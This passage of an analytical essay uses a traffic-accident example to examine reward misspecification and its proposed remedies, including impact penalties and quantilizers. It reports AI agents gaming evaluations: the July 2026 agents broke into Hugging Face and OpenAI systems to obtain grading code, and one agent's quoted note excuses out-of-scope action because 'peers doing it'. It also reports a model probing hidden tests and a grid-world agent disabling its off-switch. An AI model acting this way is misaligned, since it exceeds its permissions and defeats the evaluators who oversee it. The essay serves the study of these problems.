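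An ethical AI could also favour a drastic plan. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) treats moral alignment and safety as different properties, and an AI can have either without the other. An abusive chatbot that only a few unbothered researchers can talk to is safe but not moral. An AI that sincerely maximises the general good might sacrifice many human test subjects. A traffic system that had learned ethics well could conclude that no amount of convenience justifies a child's death, and close the roads.

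D'Alessandro would put safety before morality where the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, partly because nobody can be very sure that an AI is moral. For an AI to be moral, its rules would have to be correct, its training would have to instil them, and it would have to apply them well and approximate well where it can't find an exact answer. If developers were 90% sure of each of these four conditions, and the conditions were independent, the developers would be only 66% sure that all four held.

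### What language models changed

A current language model asked how a city could have fewer traffic accidents will list ordinary measures, such as lower speed limits, safer crossings, better junctions and more checks for drunk drivers. If asked about removing the residents, it can explain what is wrong with the idea, because it learned from text by people who took the objections for granted. So systems that cannot take over a city already largely understand what was meant, in the sense that they can predict what residents would accept.

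Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger more optimistic, because it could openly tell people which outcomes were good or bad nearly as well as an average person. Barnett agreed that the three had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But they had also said it would be hard to *specify* human values, meaning to obtain a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is. This takes more than a system that understands human values, since such a system may lie about them or stay silent. Barnett expected developers would soon be able to ask a model about any outcome and use the answer as an adequate value function.

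Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what its users intended rather than what they literally said, without claiming that it cared about maximising human value. He also predicted that AI systems in the near future would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling Mickey Mouse's cauldron. A year later, he restated the point more simply, saying that many people who worried about AI around 2015 had expected it to follow an instruction rigidly to its logical extreme, which language models typically don't do.

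Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this missed a step. He argued that a capable AI will learn to predict human wishes in all their complexity, and that this was always the easy part. The complexity matters because someone has to get those same wishes into the AI's *preferences*, which is harder and more dangerous than putting something simple there.

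One commenter suggested a compromise on Barnett's behalf, that the code for the preference could now be very short because a program need only call GPT and ask it what is good. Another replied that it takes equally little code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. A third objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside the system could follow every step of the system's reasoning.

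The phone call is a poor comparison for that reason, but a better objection to using a model's verdicts as the objective is that a hard enough search could exploit the model's errors. Suppose the city's planner scores each plan by how highly a language model rates the expected result. The verdicts would be sensible for ordinary plans. But the planner searches for the plan with the highest score, and among millions of candidates there may be a few bad ones that the model happens to rate very highly. Like a count of accidents, the verdict is a proxy, though a far better one.

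Another participant asked what evidence there was that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not have them. Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the question had always been whether powerful AI would care *robustly*, meaning that it would care about nothing else, generalise correctly, and keep caring under much stronger optimisation. Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers could, without relying on separate filters, build models that users cannot trick into ignoring their guardrails.

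Much of the argument was about who had said what in 2008, and both sides found quotations. Bensinger conceded, in a remark that Barnett quotes, that neither Yudkowsky nor Bensinger had predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approved of somebody's quip that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". But AI systems learned to understand English sentences years before they could do much to control Earth's destiny. Developers can therefore use that understanding while they can still correct the system, for instance by training it on written principles.

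Barnett is right about the simplest form of the traffic example. A language-model agent is unlikely to misread "minimise traffic accidents" and close the roads as a result. Kovarik's question remains open, and evidence about how agents behave under pressure is directly relevant to it.

### Agents that could tell they were breaking the rules

In June 2025, METR reported on models that had gamed the tasks it gave them, even though they could say that the people who set the tasks did not want this. The models understood what was meant well enough, but did not act on it.

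The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation did the same thing on a much larger scale. METR's investigation, published that August, found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, five agents built on others' work on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A planning agent that targeted the accident database would be doing something similar.

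The agents left written reasoning, some of which the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes in Social Europe. In one note, an agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A literal optimiser of the kind Bensinger described would consider its makers' intentions only to predict how they might react. In the note, the intended scope appears as a reason to stop, but two other considerations outweigh it, that the task was impossible and that others were already doing it. People give excuses like these. If the note reflects what drove the behaviour, the agents had some motivation to respect their instructions but did not follow them under pressure. However, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to the causes of its behaviour, and a model that suspects it is being tested may not act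 as it would elsewhere.

If a city gave each district its own planning agent, and one agent lowered its accident total by reclassifying injuries as minor, the others might use that as an excuse to do the same.

These agents cheated on tasks and broke into computers to do well in an evaluation. None pursued a simple objective to its logical extreme, as an AI would if it immobilised a city to prevent traffic accidents. Their behaviour suggests that falsified records and unauthorised access are realistic worries if a current system is given the traffic goal. It is much weaker evidence that the system would kill everyone to prevent accidents, because that plan has no comparable excuse and a language model has every reason to recognise it as monstrous.

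### Bad metrics or too much capability

In Social Europe, Acemoglu rejects the idea that models like these have become too advanced. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if people train and monitor them better. He blames how companies train them, which he thinks produces "distorted intelligence". Reinforcement learning pushes models towards high scores on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and test results, so they learn to game the measures, sound sure of wrong answers and flatter. He notes that Anthropic also traced its recent security breaches to "recklessness", which the company described as a willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

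He suspects that the damage accumulates. To make a model better at coding or legal work, a company adjusts the whole network instead of building a separate system. Each round of adjustment may fit the model too closely to one set of scores and distort its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. He admits that nobody can be sure of this, because the models are so complex and opaque. Others see the Hugging Face incident as a sign that a powerful model wants control, but he sees a powerful model that can't be reliably steered or stopped. The models became powerful because companies could improve their capabilities by adding computing power.

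This conflicts with the traffic argument less than it seems to. The traffic example describes a system that relentlessly pursues an imperfect number, and most people who worry about the example would agree that the number is at fault. The disagreement is about whether greater capability makes a bad number more dangerous. In the July incident it clearly did. A weaker model with the same training might have been just as likely to try to break into Hugging Face, but it would have failed.

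His proposed remedy, also in Social Europe, is to use simpler measures that are harder to game and to confine models to narrow jobs. Simplicity is doubtful protection, because the number of accidents in a city is a very simple measure and a system can still game it by stopping the traffic or editing the records. The ramp-metering designers mentioned earlier did better by making their reward more complicated, adding a penalty for long queues.

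The case for giving AI systems narrow jobs is stronger and resembles Drexler's. The simulated cars that blocked a motorway ramp had a narrow job and a bad measure of success. The narrow job didn't prevent them from gaming the measure, but it did limit the harm to one ramp.

Acemoglu also asks which humans and whose objectives matter, a question that applies to traffic even if everything else goes well. A parent, a taxi driver and a wheelchair user who depends on a car could all ask for fewer accidents but want different kinds of city. Even if a system understood all three perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much delay is acceptable to prevent an accident.

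## Whether developers can foresee and forbid the extreme solutions

If developers could predict and forbid the bad plans a traffic system might choose, it would matter much less whether the system took account of what people meant. Steven Pinker thinks ordinary engineering already handles this. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, think the task may be beyond human ability.

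### The case from ordinary engineering

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, taken from a 2018 book, Pinker attacks stories such as one about an AI that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such stories "self-refuting", partly because he doubts that anyone clever enough to build the machine would give it control of everything without testing it first.

Pinker thinks AI develops like any other technology. Engineers build it in small steps, design it to satisfy many conditions, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it afterwards. Before writing any code, an engineer asked to minimise a city's traffic accidents would want to know how much traffic the city needed. Pinker thinks intelligence consists of choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so he doesn't regard this balancing as a safety feature that somebody might forget to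 install. In remarks republished in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he called a machine that pursued one goal and ignored every other "artificially stupid", and unlike anything a technologically sophisticated society would invent and empower.

Pinker adds an argument from history in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Western societies once tolerated shocking numbers of deaths in factories, homes and vehicles. Then governments and engineers used accident statistics to improve regulations, devices and designs, and the death rates fell by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. The argument applies well to roads, because governments with real power over the streets spent decades trying to reduce road deaths without abolishing traffic.

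However, engineers can learn from accident statistics only after accidents have happened. This is tolerable when each failure kills a few people and the engineers can then improve the next car, but it doesn't help with a failure that nobody can correct afterwards.

Russell and Norvig consider it very hard, and perhaps impossible, for people to "anticipate and rule out in advance" every disastrous way a machine could achieve its objective. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020), Russell also argues that adding more goals wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can include and correctly weight all the goals, exceptions and caveats, or even know what the right ones are.

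Pinker quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. But it is easier to make a bridge safe than an optimiser. A gap in a bridge's specification does harm only if wind or traffic happens to expose it, whereas an optimiser searches the plans its specification allows, and a plan that exploits a gap may well score highest.

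Today's commercial models offer a partial check on Pinker's claim, because companies do test and adjust them, and the results are mixed. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model tried to slip exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and extracted hidden source code that contained an expected answer. But the blogger Nostalgebraist reports that the same model does useful routine software work without looking for a grader. When a city tells an agent to minimise a number, the task is much more like a scored test than like routine work.

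### Patching the city

The city with two dials is simple enough to show what happens when engineers add conditions one at a time. It has 0.002 × *D* × *v*² accidents a day, where *D* is the distance driven each day in millions of kilometres and *v* is the speed in km/h. At the start, *D* is 20 and *v* is 50, which gives 100 accidents a day. If the engineers add no conditions, the system minimises accidents by stopping the traffic.

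Suppose an engineer sees this plan in a simulation and requires travel to stay at or above 18 million kilometres a day. The system can no longer empty the streets, so it sets *D* to 18 and slows traffic to a crawl. At 1 km/h there are 0.04 accidents a day, but the city's drivers spend a total of 18 million hours a day in their cars, or 18 hours each if there are a million drivers.

The engineer then adds a minimum average speed of 30 km/h. The system settles on both limits, and the number of accidents is

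0.002 × 18 × 30² = 32.4

Accidents have fallen by two-thirds. At the earlier prices of 10 euros an hour and 50,000 euros an accident, each kilometre costs 42 cents in time and accidents, down from 45. People travel 2 million fewer kilometres, and some will miss those journeys, but many residents would probably vote for this. Two conditions were enough to turn a disastrous system into a fairly good one, much as Pinker would predict.

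The two conditions were enough because the system could control only two things. If it could also send out driverless cars, it could keep the residents at home, as in the immobilised city, and still meet both conditions by running empty cars on the quiet motorway from the earlier example, which has 0.1 accidents per million kilometres. Driving eighteen million kilometres a day there would produce 1.8 accidents.

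If the engineer counts only cars with people in them, the system can still reduce accidents by choosing who drives. Suppose the youngest and oldest drivers cover 2 million of the city's 20 million kilometres and crash four times as often per kilometre as everyone else. Taking away their licences cuts the distance to exactly 18 million kilometres and accidents to about 25 a day. If the engineer forbids that too, and the score comes from the police database, the system can lower the count by no longer recording collisions without injuries.

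| Newest condition or power | What the system does | Accidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops all traffic | 0 |
| At least 18 million km a day | Slows traffic to a crawl | 0.04 at 1 km/h |
| Average speed of at least 30 km/h | Settles on both limits | 32.4 |
| The system gains control of driverless cars | Sends empty cars round a motorway | 1.8 |
| Only cars with people in them count | Bans the riskiest drivers | 25 |
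| Every driver keeps their licence | Stops recording collisions without injuries | 32.4, of which it records 10.8 |

The last figure assumes that two-thirds of collisions injure nobody. Every condition in the table blocked the plan the engineer had in mind, but each time the best remaining plan used something the conditions didn't cover.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Nearest unblocked strategy* names this pattern. If developers add a penalty that covers the plan a system rates highest, the next-best plan may be the most similar one that avoids the penalty.

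Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, so it tries to invent a new one. They then penalise the broader category of an AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. The programmers block each of these plans, and it goes back to helping landladies. It keeps getting cleverer, and by the time it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, the programmers can no longer change its goal against its will.

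In this story, the programmers catch every plan but the last before the AI carries it out. Each time, the AI behaves well for a while because it cannot think of another bad plan, and the programmers can easily mistake this for success. The problem returns when more plans become available to the AI, as happened when the traffic system gained control of driverless cars.

Something similar happened in the early 1980s with a real program, Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each player to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. A reader commenting under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Lenat as saying that the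 changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. In one of the new designs, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not slow down the rest of the fleet.

People also do this. Arbital notes that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to one that is barely legal.

According to Arbital, the pattern has three preconditions: the system is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the situation is too complicated for anyone to describe every similar plan, and people can't define exactly what they value in it. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second, because anyone can check all nine squares and see that no other square works like the centre. Chess is complicated, but its programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't need to keep patching their definition of a good final position.

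### When patching works

Suppose that 20 plans score better than the best plan residents would accept, and that each patch blocks only the plan the system has just tried. A perfect optimiser would start with the highest-scoring plan and work down the list, so the engineers would need 20 patches. For a signal controller in a simulator, this might take a week. But if one of the 20 plans locks the engineers out of the system, the optimiser will reach it however quickly they patch the others, unless they foresee it or their patches cover more than one plan at a time.

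So patching works best when the system has few actions, searches slowly enough for people to keep up, and makes mistakes they can reverse. A controller that sets speed limits meets all three conditions. An agent that can write and run any program has far more than 20 possible plans, but its developers can still patch it if they catch bad plans early and stay in control.

How an agent responds to correction also matters. MINT Research reports Nostalgebraist's distinction between two effects of training on rewards. Some models acquire fixed habits, such as taking instructions too literally, which can persist even after a user explicitly corrects them. Others pursue the reward flexibly and change their strategy when they meet an obstacle. The nearest unblocked strategy problem arises with these flexible models. A model with a fixed habit would be more likely to repeat the forbidden plan than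 to look for a similar one.

In a comment on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it unlikely that people would ever build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He read the argument as a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals altogether, and expected reasonable people to work on better designs. His view is close to Pinker's, that competent engineers would not build the machine in the story, though Christiano reached it by agreeing that patching would fail.

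Engineers do build small systems of this kind, however. The designers of the motorway controller patched its reward by adding a steep penalty for long queues, and the researchers in Tartu proposed a similar patch, a new penalty for running red lights. Both groups had good reason to expect their patches to work, since their systems could do very little. Patching would be more dangerous at a company that had relied on it for several weaker models and saw no reason to change its methods for a stronger one.

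### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with instructions that can't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward to a contract. A complete contract would specify what each side owes the other in every possible situation, and no real contract does. A contract might say only "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200", but neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

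Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace the gaps in contracts to causes that also affect rewards. People can't think of every situation, and writing down all the ones they do think of costs too much. Courts can't verify some things that matter, just as developers can't build some things that matter into a reward with existing techniques. People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so they agree with Russell and Norvig about foresight.

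Yet people sign incomplete contracts every day without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and it knocks over a vase in its way because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk round it. She knows that the contract has implied terms and that if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Neither she nor her employer had to foresee the vase, because courts and social norms supply the missing terms.

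If a city hired a contractor to reduce accidents and the contractor welded gates across every street, no court would accept the defence that the contract hadn't forbidden it. The contractor would know this and wouldn't try. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward. Language models can now usually infer the terms an instruction leaves out, but it is harder to find an equivalent of the court. The threat of damages restrains a contractor who wants to keep the money. It restrains an AI system only if something in the system's training or objective makes it avoid penalties. Courts also act after the event, which is too late if the harm is irreparable.

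Adding the missing rule can cause new problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the worker should perhaps break the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from 2016, describes an AI that has to cure cancer without killing anyone. It could release a deadly virus and argue that the virus did the killing. A stricter rule, against causing any human to die, might forbid the cure, because one of the million people it saved would probably go on to murder someone. The stricter rule would also forbid every possible traffic plan, since people will die on the roads if cars keep moving and will die waiting for ambulances if they stop.

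Another remedy, from economics, is to weaken the incentive. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may neglect what tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might similarly reward a self-driving car less strongly for speed, since considerate driving is much harder to reward. The city could reward its system less for each accident prevented, which would weaken the incentive to sacrifice whatever the city can't measure.

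### What the authors of safety rules missed

Legislators have had decades to notice the side effects of road-safety rules. American states began to require car seats for small children in 1977. The early laws typically covered children aged one to three, but states kept raising the age limit, and the median is now eight. Many cars can't fit three child seats in the back, so a family with two young children may need a bigger car before having a third.

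Nickerson and Solomon (2020), in *Car Seats as Contraception*, tested whether car seat laws affect births. They used census data to reconstruct when women had their children, then compared families whose children were the same ages but who lived under different age limits for car seats. A six-year-old and a four-year-old, for example, would both need seats in some states and years but not in others. When both children needed seats, the woman's chance of giving birth that year was 0.73 percentage points lower, a relative fall of about 8% from the usual 9.36% for women aged 18 to 35 with two children.

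The effect appeared in the households where a crowded back seat would produce it. It was limited to households with access to a car, and concentrated in those with an adult man, where adults were more likely to occupy both front seats. Nickerson and Solomon found no significant effect on women with only one child in a car seat. They estimate that the laws permanently reduced births by about 8,000 in 2017 and by 145,000 since 1980. Their best estimate is that the laws saved 57 children's lives in 2017, and their most favourable estimate is 140. In most versions of the analysis, they could not rule out that the laws saved nobody. The published version, Nickerson and Solomon (2024), reports the same main figures.

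Critics have questioned both sides of the comparison. *Do Car Seat Mandates Reduce the Number of Children Families Have?* (2020) points out that the study is correlational and has to control for many other influences on births. Nickerson and Solomon also admit that the size of the effect is puzzling, because a bigger car costs little compared with raising a child. They suggest that parents may weigh an immediate expense more heavily than distant ones.

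*Successful Scientific Replication and Extension of Levitt (2008)* (2014) supports the low estimate of lives saved. It confirms an earlier finding that child seats save no more lives than seat belts at ages two to six, and extends it to 2011. But *On Car Seats as Contraception* discusses two studies in which seats reduced injuries, by 55% at ages four to eight and by 29% at ages eight to twelve. Neither study was large enough to measure deaths, and according to the post, their controls may have been inadequate. Car-seat laws may therefore prevent many injuries even if they prevent few deaths.

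These data can't settle the ethical question of whether a birth that never happens is a loss comparable to a death. The study is evidence about foresight as long as legislators overlooked a real effect, and even a tenth of the estimate would mean 800 fewer births a year. Nickerson and Solomon think policymakers probably underestimated the effect, since people rarely discussed it. They note that a federal agency is responsible for reducing crash deaths, while no equivalent agency is responsible for increasing births. The feedback that Pinker praises came from accident statistics, which don't record births. If a system scored these laws by the number of children killed in crashes, the missing births would slightly improve the laws' score, because fewer children would be riding in cars.

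Chinese officials, unlike anyone involved with the car-seat laws, had a strong reason to look for a loophole in the "death ceilings" described earlier, which covered deaths at work rather than on the roads. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the American Economic Association, Ray Fisman explains that he and Yongxiang Wang detected the manipulation by dividing each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so that any figure above 1 was a failure. A great many provinces came in at exactly 1 or just below. For example, a province with a ceiling of 1,300 would report 1,300 deaths but not 1,301. The figures showed no such sharp break even as late as the third quarter of each year, which suggests that officials adjusted them at the end.

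Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, roughly what the targets required. Fisman claims only that officials found some way to fudge the numbers, not that they hid bodies. He compares this to reports that police in Chicago had reclassified homicides as natural deaths. He chose to study deaths because they should be among the hardest outcomes to fake.

The targets may also have made some workplaces safer. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that workers at politically connected Chinese firms died at two to three times the rate of workers at other firms, and that the gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet targets to win promotion. Regulators with targets may have enforced the rules on firms they would otherwise have left alone, though manipulated reports could also explain the smaller gap.

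### Each bad plan, or only its kind

Fisman advises people who design incentives to imagine being the people who will face them. A designer who did this for the death ceilings could have predicted, even without knowing how, that officials would manipulate the figures, and could have asked for independent counts. Similarly, the traffic engineer's first condition, which required 18 million kilometres of travel, ruled out every plan that would reduce travel below that level. The engineer didn't have to think of any of these plans, whether they involved banning cars, cutting off fuel or frightening people into staying at home.

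This makes the task much smaller than Russell and Norvig's sentence suggests. Developers who limit outcomes in this way have to foresee what people would hate to lose, rather than every route to disaster, and find a measure of it that the system can't satisfy with empty cars. But the car-seat laws show that people can overlook an effect as important as whether families have another child.

Developers could also try to have the system learn from examples what kind of plan to avoid. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owners forbid it to break white vases. It breaks a blue one, then a red one, and they add a rule each time. The post proposes giving the robot all these rules as examples and having it work out what they have in common, presumably that it shouldn't break vases.

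One reader objected that real patches are never so narrow. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones. Arbital's answer to this kind of objection is that people underestimate how much a simple word covers. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it describes is extremely complicated, and a few labelled examples would not be enough to define it. This argument was stronger before language models, which have learned many such words from how people use them.

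Another reader argued that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. A third replied that this helps only when the rule people want is also the simplest one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits may be "get the button pressed".

The traffic engineer's patches have the same ambiguity. A system that studied the bans on crawling traffic, empty cars and confiscated licences might infer that it should not take away things residents rely on, or it might infer that it should avoid plans the engineer will notice. Every patch fits both rules, because the engineer could ban only plans that somebody had noticed.

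## Ways to exclude extreme solutions without listing them

Researchers have looked for limits that would cover even the extreme plans nobody has thought of. These limits restrict how much a system may change its surroundings, how hard it may search for a solution, how literally it takes its objective, or what it may do without permission.

### Penalties for changing the world

An impact penalty takes points away from a system for changing the world, whether or not anyone has said which changes matter. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the reasoning. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for will usually be for the worse. The system maximises

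task reward − *λ* × distance from a baseline

where the baseline is some version of the world that the designer considers safe, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

A simple measure of distance is whether the system could still get back to the baseline. But a system that has broken one vase can't get back, so it could break another 99 without any further penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, avoid this by counting how much of the world the system has put out of its own reach. If *s* is the present state and *b* is the baseline, their *relative reachability* penalty is the average, over every possible state *x*, of

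max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

Here *R*(*s*, *x*) measures how easily the system could get from *s* to *x*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. In the simplest version, it is the chance of ever reaching *x*.

Suppose a city has ten possible states, all within the system's reach, and six of them need working cars. Scrapping every car would put those six out of reach, for a penalty of 0.6, the fraction of states lost. Killing everyone would put every state with living residents out of reach. But holding all the traffic lights at red might incur no penalty, because the system could turn them green again at any time. A version of the measure that also counts the time needed to get back would add a small penalty, and deaths in stranded ambulances would add more if the system's description of the world included them. Even so, penalising irreversible changes is weak protection against a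 harmful change that the system could reverse but never does.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the system could achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the system a set of extra goals that nobody wants it to pursue. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best score the system could still get on that goal after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

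Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

and the system maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

where *R* is the ordinary reward and Scale(*s*) is the sum of the scores after doing nothing. The extra goals need not resemble anything people want, because abilities tend to go together. Wrecking a factory's equipment hampers almost every goal that involves making things, including whichever one the owner has in mind.

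For the traffic system, take three extra goals: delivering parcels, getting patients to hospital and keeping the streets quiet. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Accidents prevented | Parcels | Patients | Quiet | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Retime a few lights | 5% | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 0.03 |
| Lower the speed limits, rebuild junctions | 30% | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.20 |
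| Scrap every vehicle | 100% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 |

If the reward is the share of accidents prevented and *λ* is 1, changing the speed limits and junctions scores 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Scrapping every vehicle scores 0, and retiming the lights scores about 0.02. The system therefore chooses the sensible option of changing the speed limits and junctions, although nobody told it not to scrap the vehicles.

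It does so only while *λ* is between about 0.88 and 1.44. With a weaker penalty it scraps the cars, and with a stronger one it retimes a few lights or does nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. Designers often start with a strong penalty and weaken it until the system does something useful. A designer who started at 3 and kept halving it would see the system do nothing at 3, retime a few lights at 1.5 and scrap every vehicle at 0.75.

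The table also shows why the method is awkward for a safety programme. Speed limits and new junctions change the three scores by 6 points in total, and 4 of those points are improvements. Any reform that prevents thousands of accidents, as the city wants, has large effects. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste, so it may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen.

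Turner and colleagues penalised improvements as well as losses to discourage the system from resisting shutdown. Suppose someone will switch the system off if it does nothing. It can achieve none of its extra goals once it is off, so avoiding shutdown would raise its scores on all of them. A formula that penalised only losses would not penalise this, but one that also counts gains would penalise it heavily. This is directly relevant to Omohundro's argument that a system would try to stay on.

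Attainable utility preservation was tested in five tiny grid worlds with 30 randomly generated extra goals. An ordinary learning program irreversibly pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The full version of attainable utility preservation avoided all three and passed two further tests for perverse incentives. In one world, five random goals were enough. A simpler version that could not look several steps ahead still disabled the switch, because the shutdown was so far in the future that the penalty missed most of its effect.

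### Compared with what?

One obvious baseline is the world as it was when the system started, but this gives the system an incentive to prevent changes that would happen without it. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. With this baseline and either their measure or Turner's, the program took the dish off the belt, because eating sushi is irreversible. A traffic system with the same baseline would lose points when residents sold their cars or the council built a cycle lane.

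Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the system had never acted. This time the conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the program earns a reward for rescuing it. But the vase is broken in the baseline, so the program is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. Under many versions of the penalty, the program collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

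In the traffic case, suppose a lower speed limit saves someone who would otherwise have died in a crash. That person is dead in the baseline, so the system is penalised for as long as they live. It could end the penalty by killing them in some way that doesn't count as a traffic accident.

Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing *at that moment*. The system is penalised once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. But it also gains nothing by preventing harm that its earlier actions will cause. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open, but the robot was already penalised for this when it opened the door, so it has no reason to close the door.

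Doing nothing can also be dangerous. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car judged against this baseline would not be penalised for spilling the passenger's coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. For traffic lights, a city's existing timetable is a better baseline than lights that stop changing. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly used ordinary human driving as the base policy when they tested their penalty on merging traffic. But in 2021, Lindner and colleagues considered safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

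Penalising a system for moving the world away from a baseline is harder if the system predicts well. Retiming one traffic light changes which cars meet at the next junction, and a good enough forecaster would foresee different crashes, different missed trains and, eventually, different marriages. Every action would then count as a large change, so the system would either do nothing or need a penalty too weak to stop real harm. Designers could have it ignore such details, but a capable system may need them to notice that it is about to hurt someone.

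These experiments used grids of a few dozen squares. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of possible states, which is infeasible for a city with 500 junctions. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted Turner's penalty to AI agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from weaker overseers, such as smaller models.

### Searching less hard

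An impact penalty doesn't weaken the system's search for high-scoring plans, so the system can exploit any gap in the penalty. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed weakening the search itself. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution, which could be the plans people might propose, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents this as a precise form of satisficing. A quantilizer avoids the problem with accepting any plan that is "good enough", because its plan has to be fairly ordinary as well as good.

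A city could approximate a quantilizer by having a language model imitate traffic planners and draft 1,000 plans. A program would estimate the number of accidents under each plan and pick one at random from the ten with the lowest estimates, so *q* is 0.01.

Taylor's safety guarantee has a short proof. Let *p*(*a*) be the chance that the base distribution produces plan *a*. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total chance of *q*, so it divides each of their chances by *q* to make them add up to 1. It gives every other plan a chance of zero. (A plan on the borderline may get something in between.) So the chance *P*(*a*) that the quantilizer picks any particular plan is never more than *p*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* would do, including harm that nobody has thought of measuring. If *c*(*a*) is never negative, then

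Σ *P*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of a plan drawn directly from the base distribution. This holds even if nobody knows *c*.

Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is ruinous. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of picking a ruinous plan is at most 100 × 1/100,000, or one in 1,000. A maximiser would pick a ruinous plan every time if that plan had the best score, as emptying the roads would.

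A smaller *q* gives better plans but more risk. The table assumes that people's plans cut accidents by 5% on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

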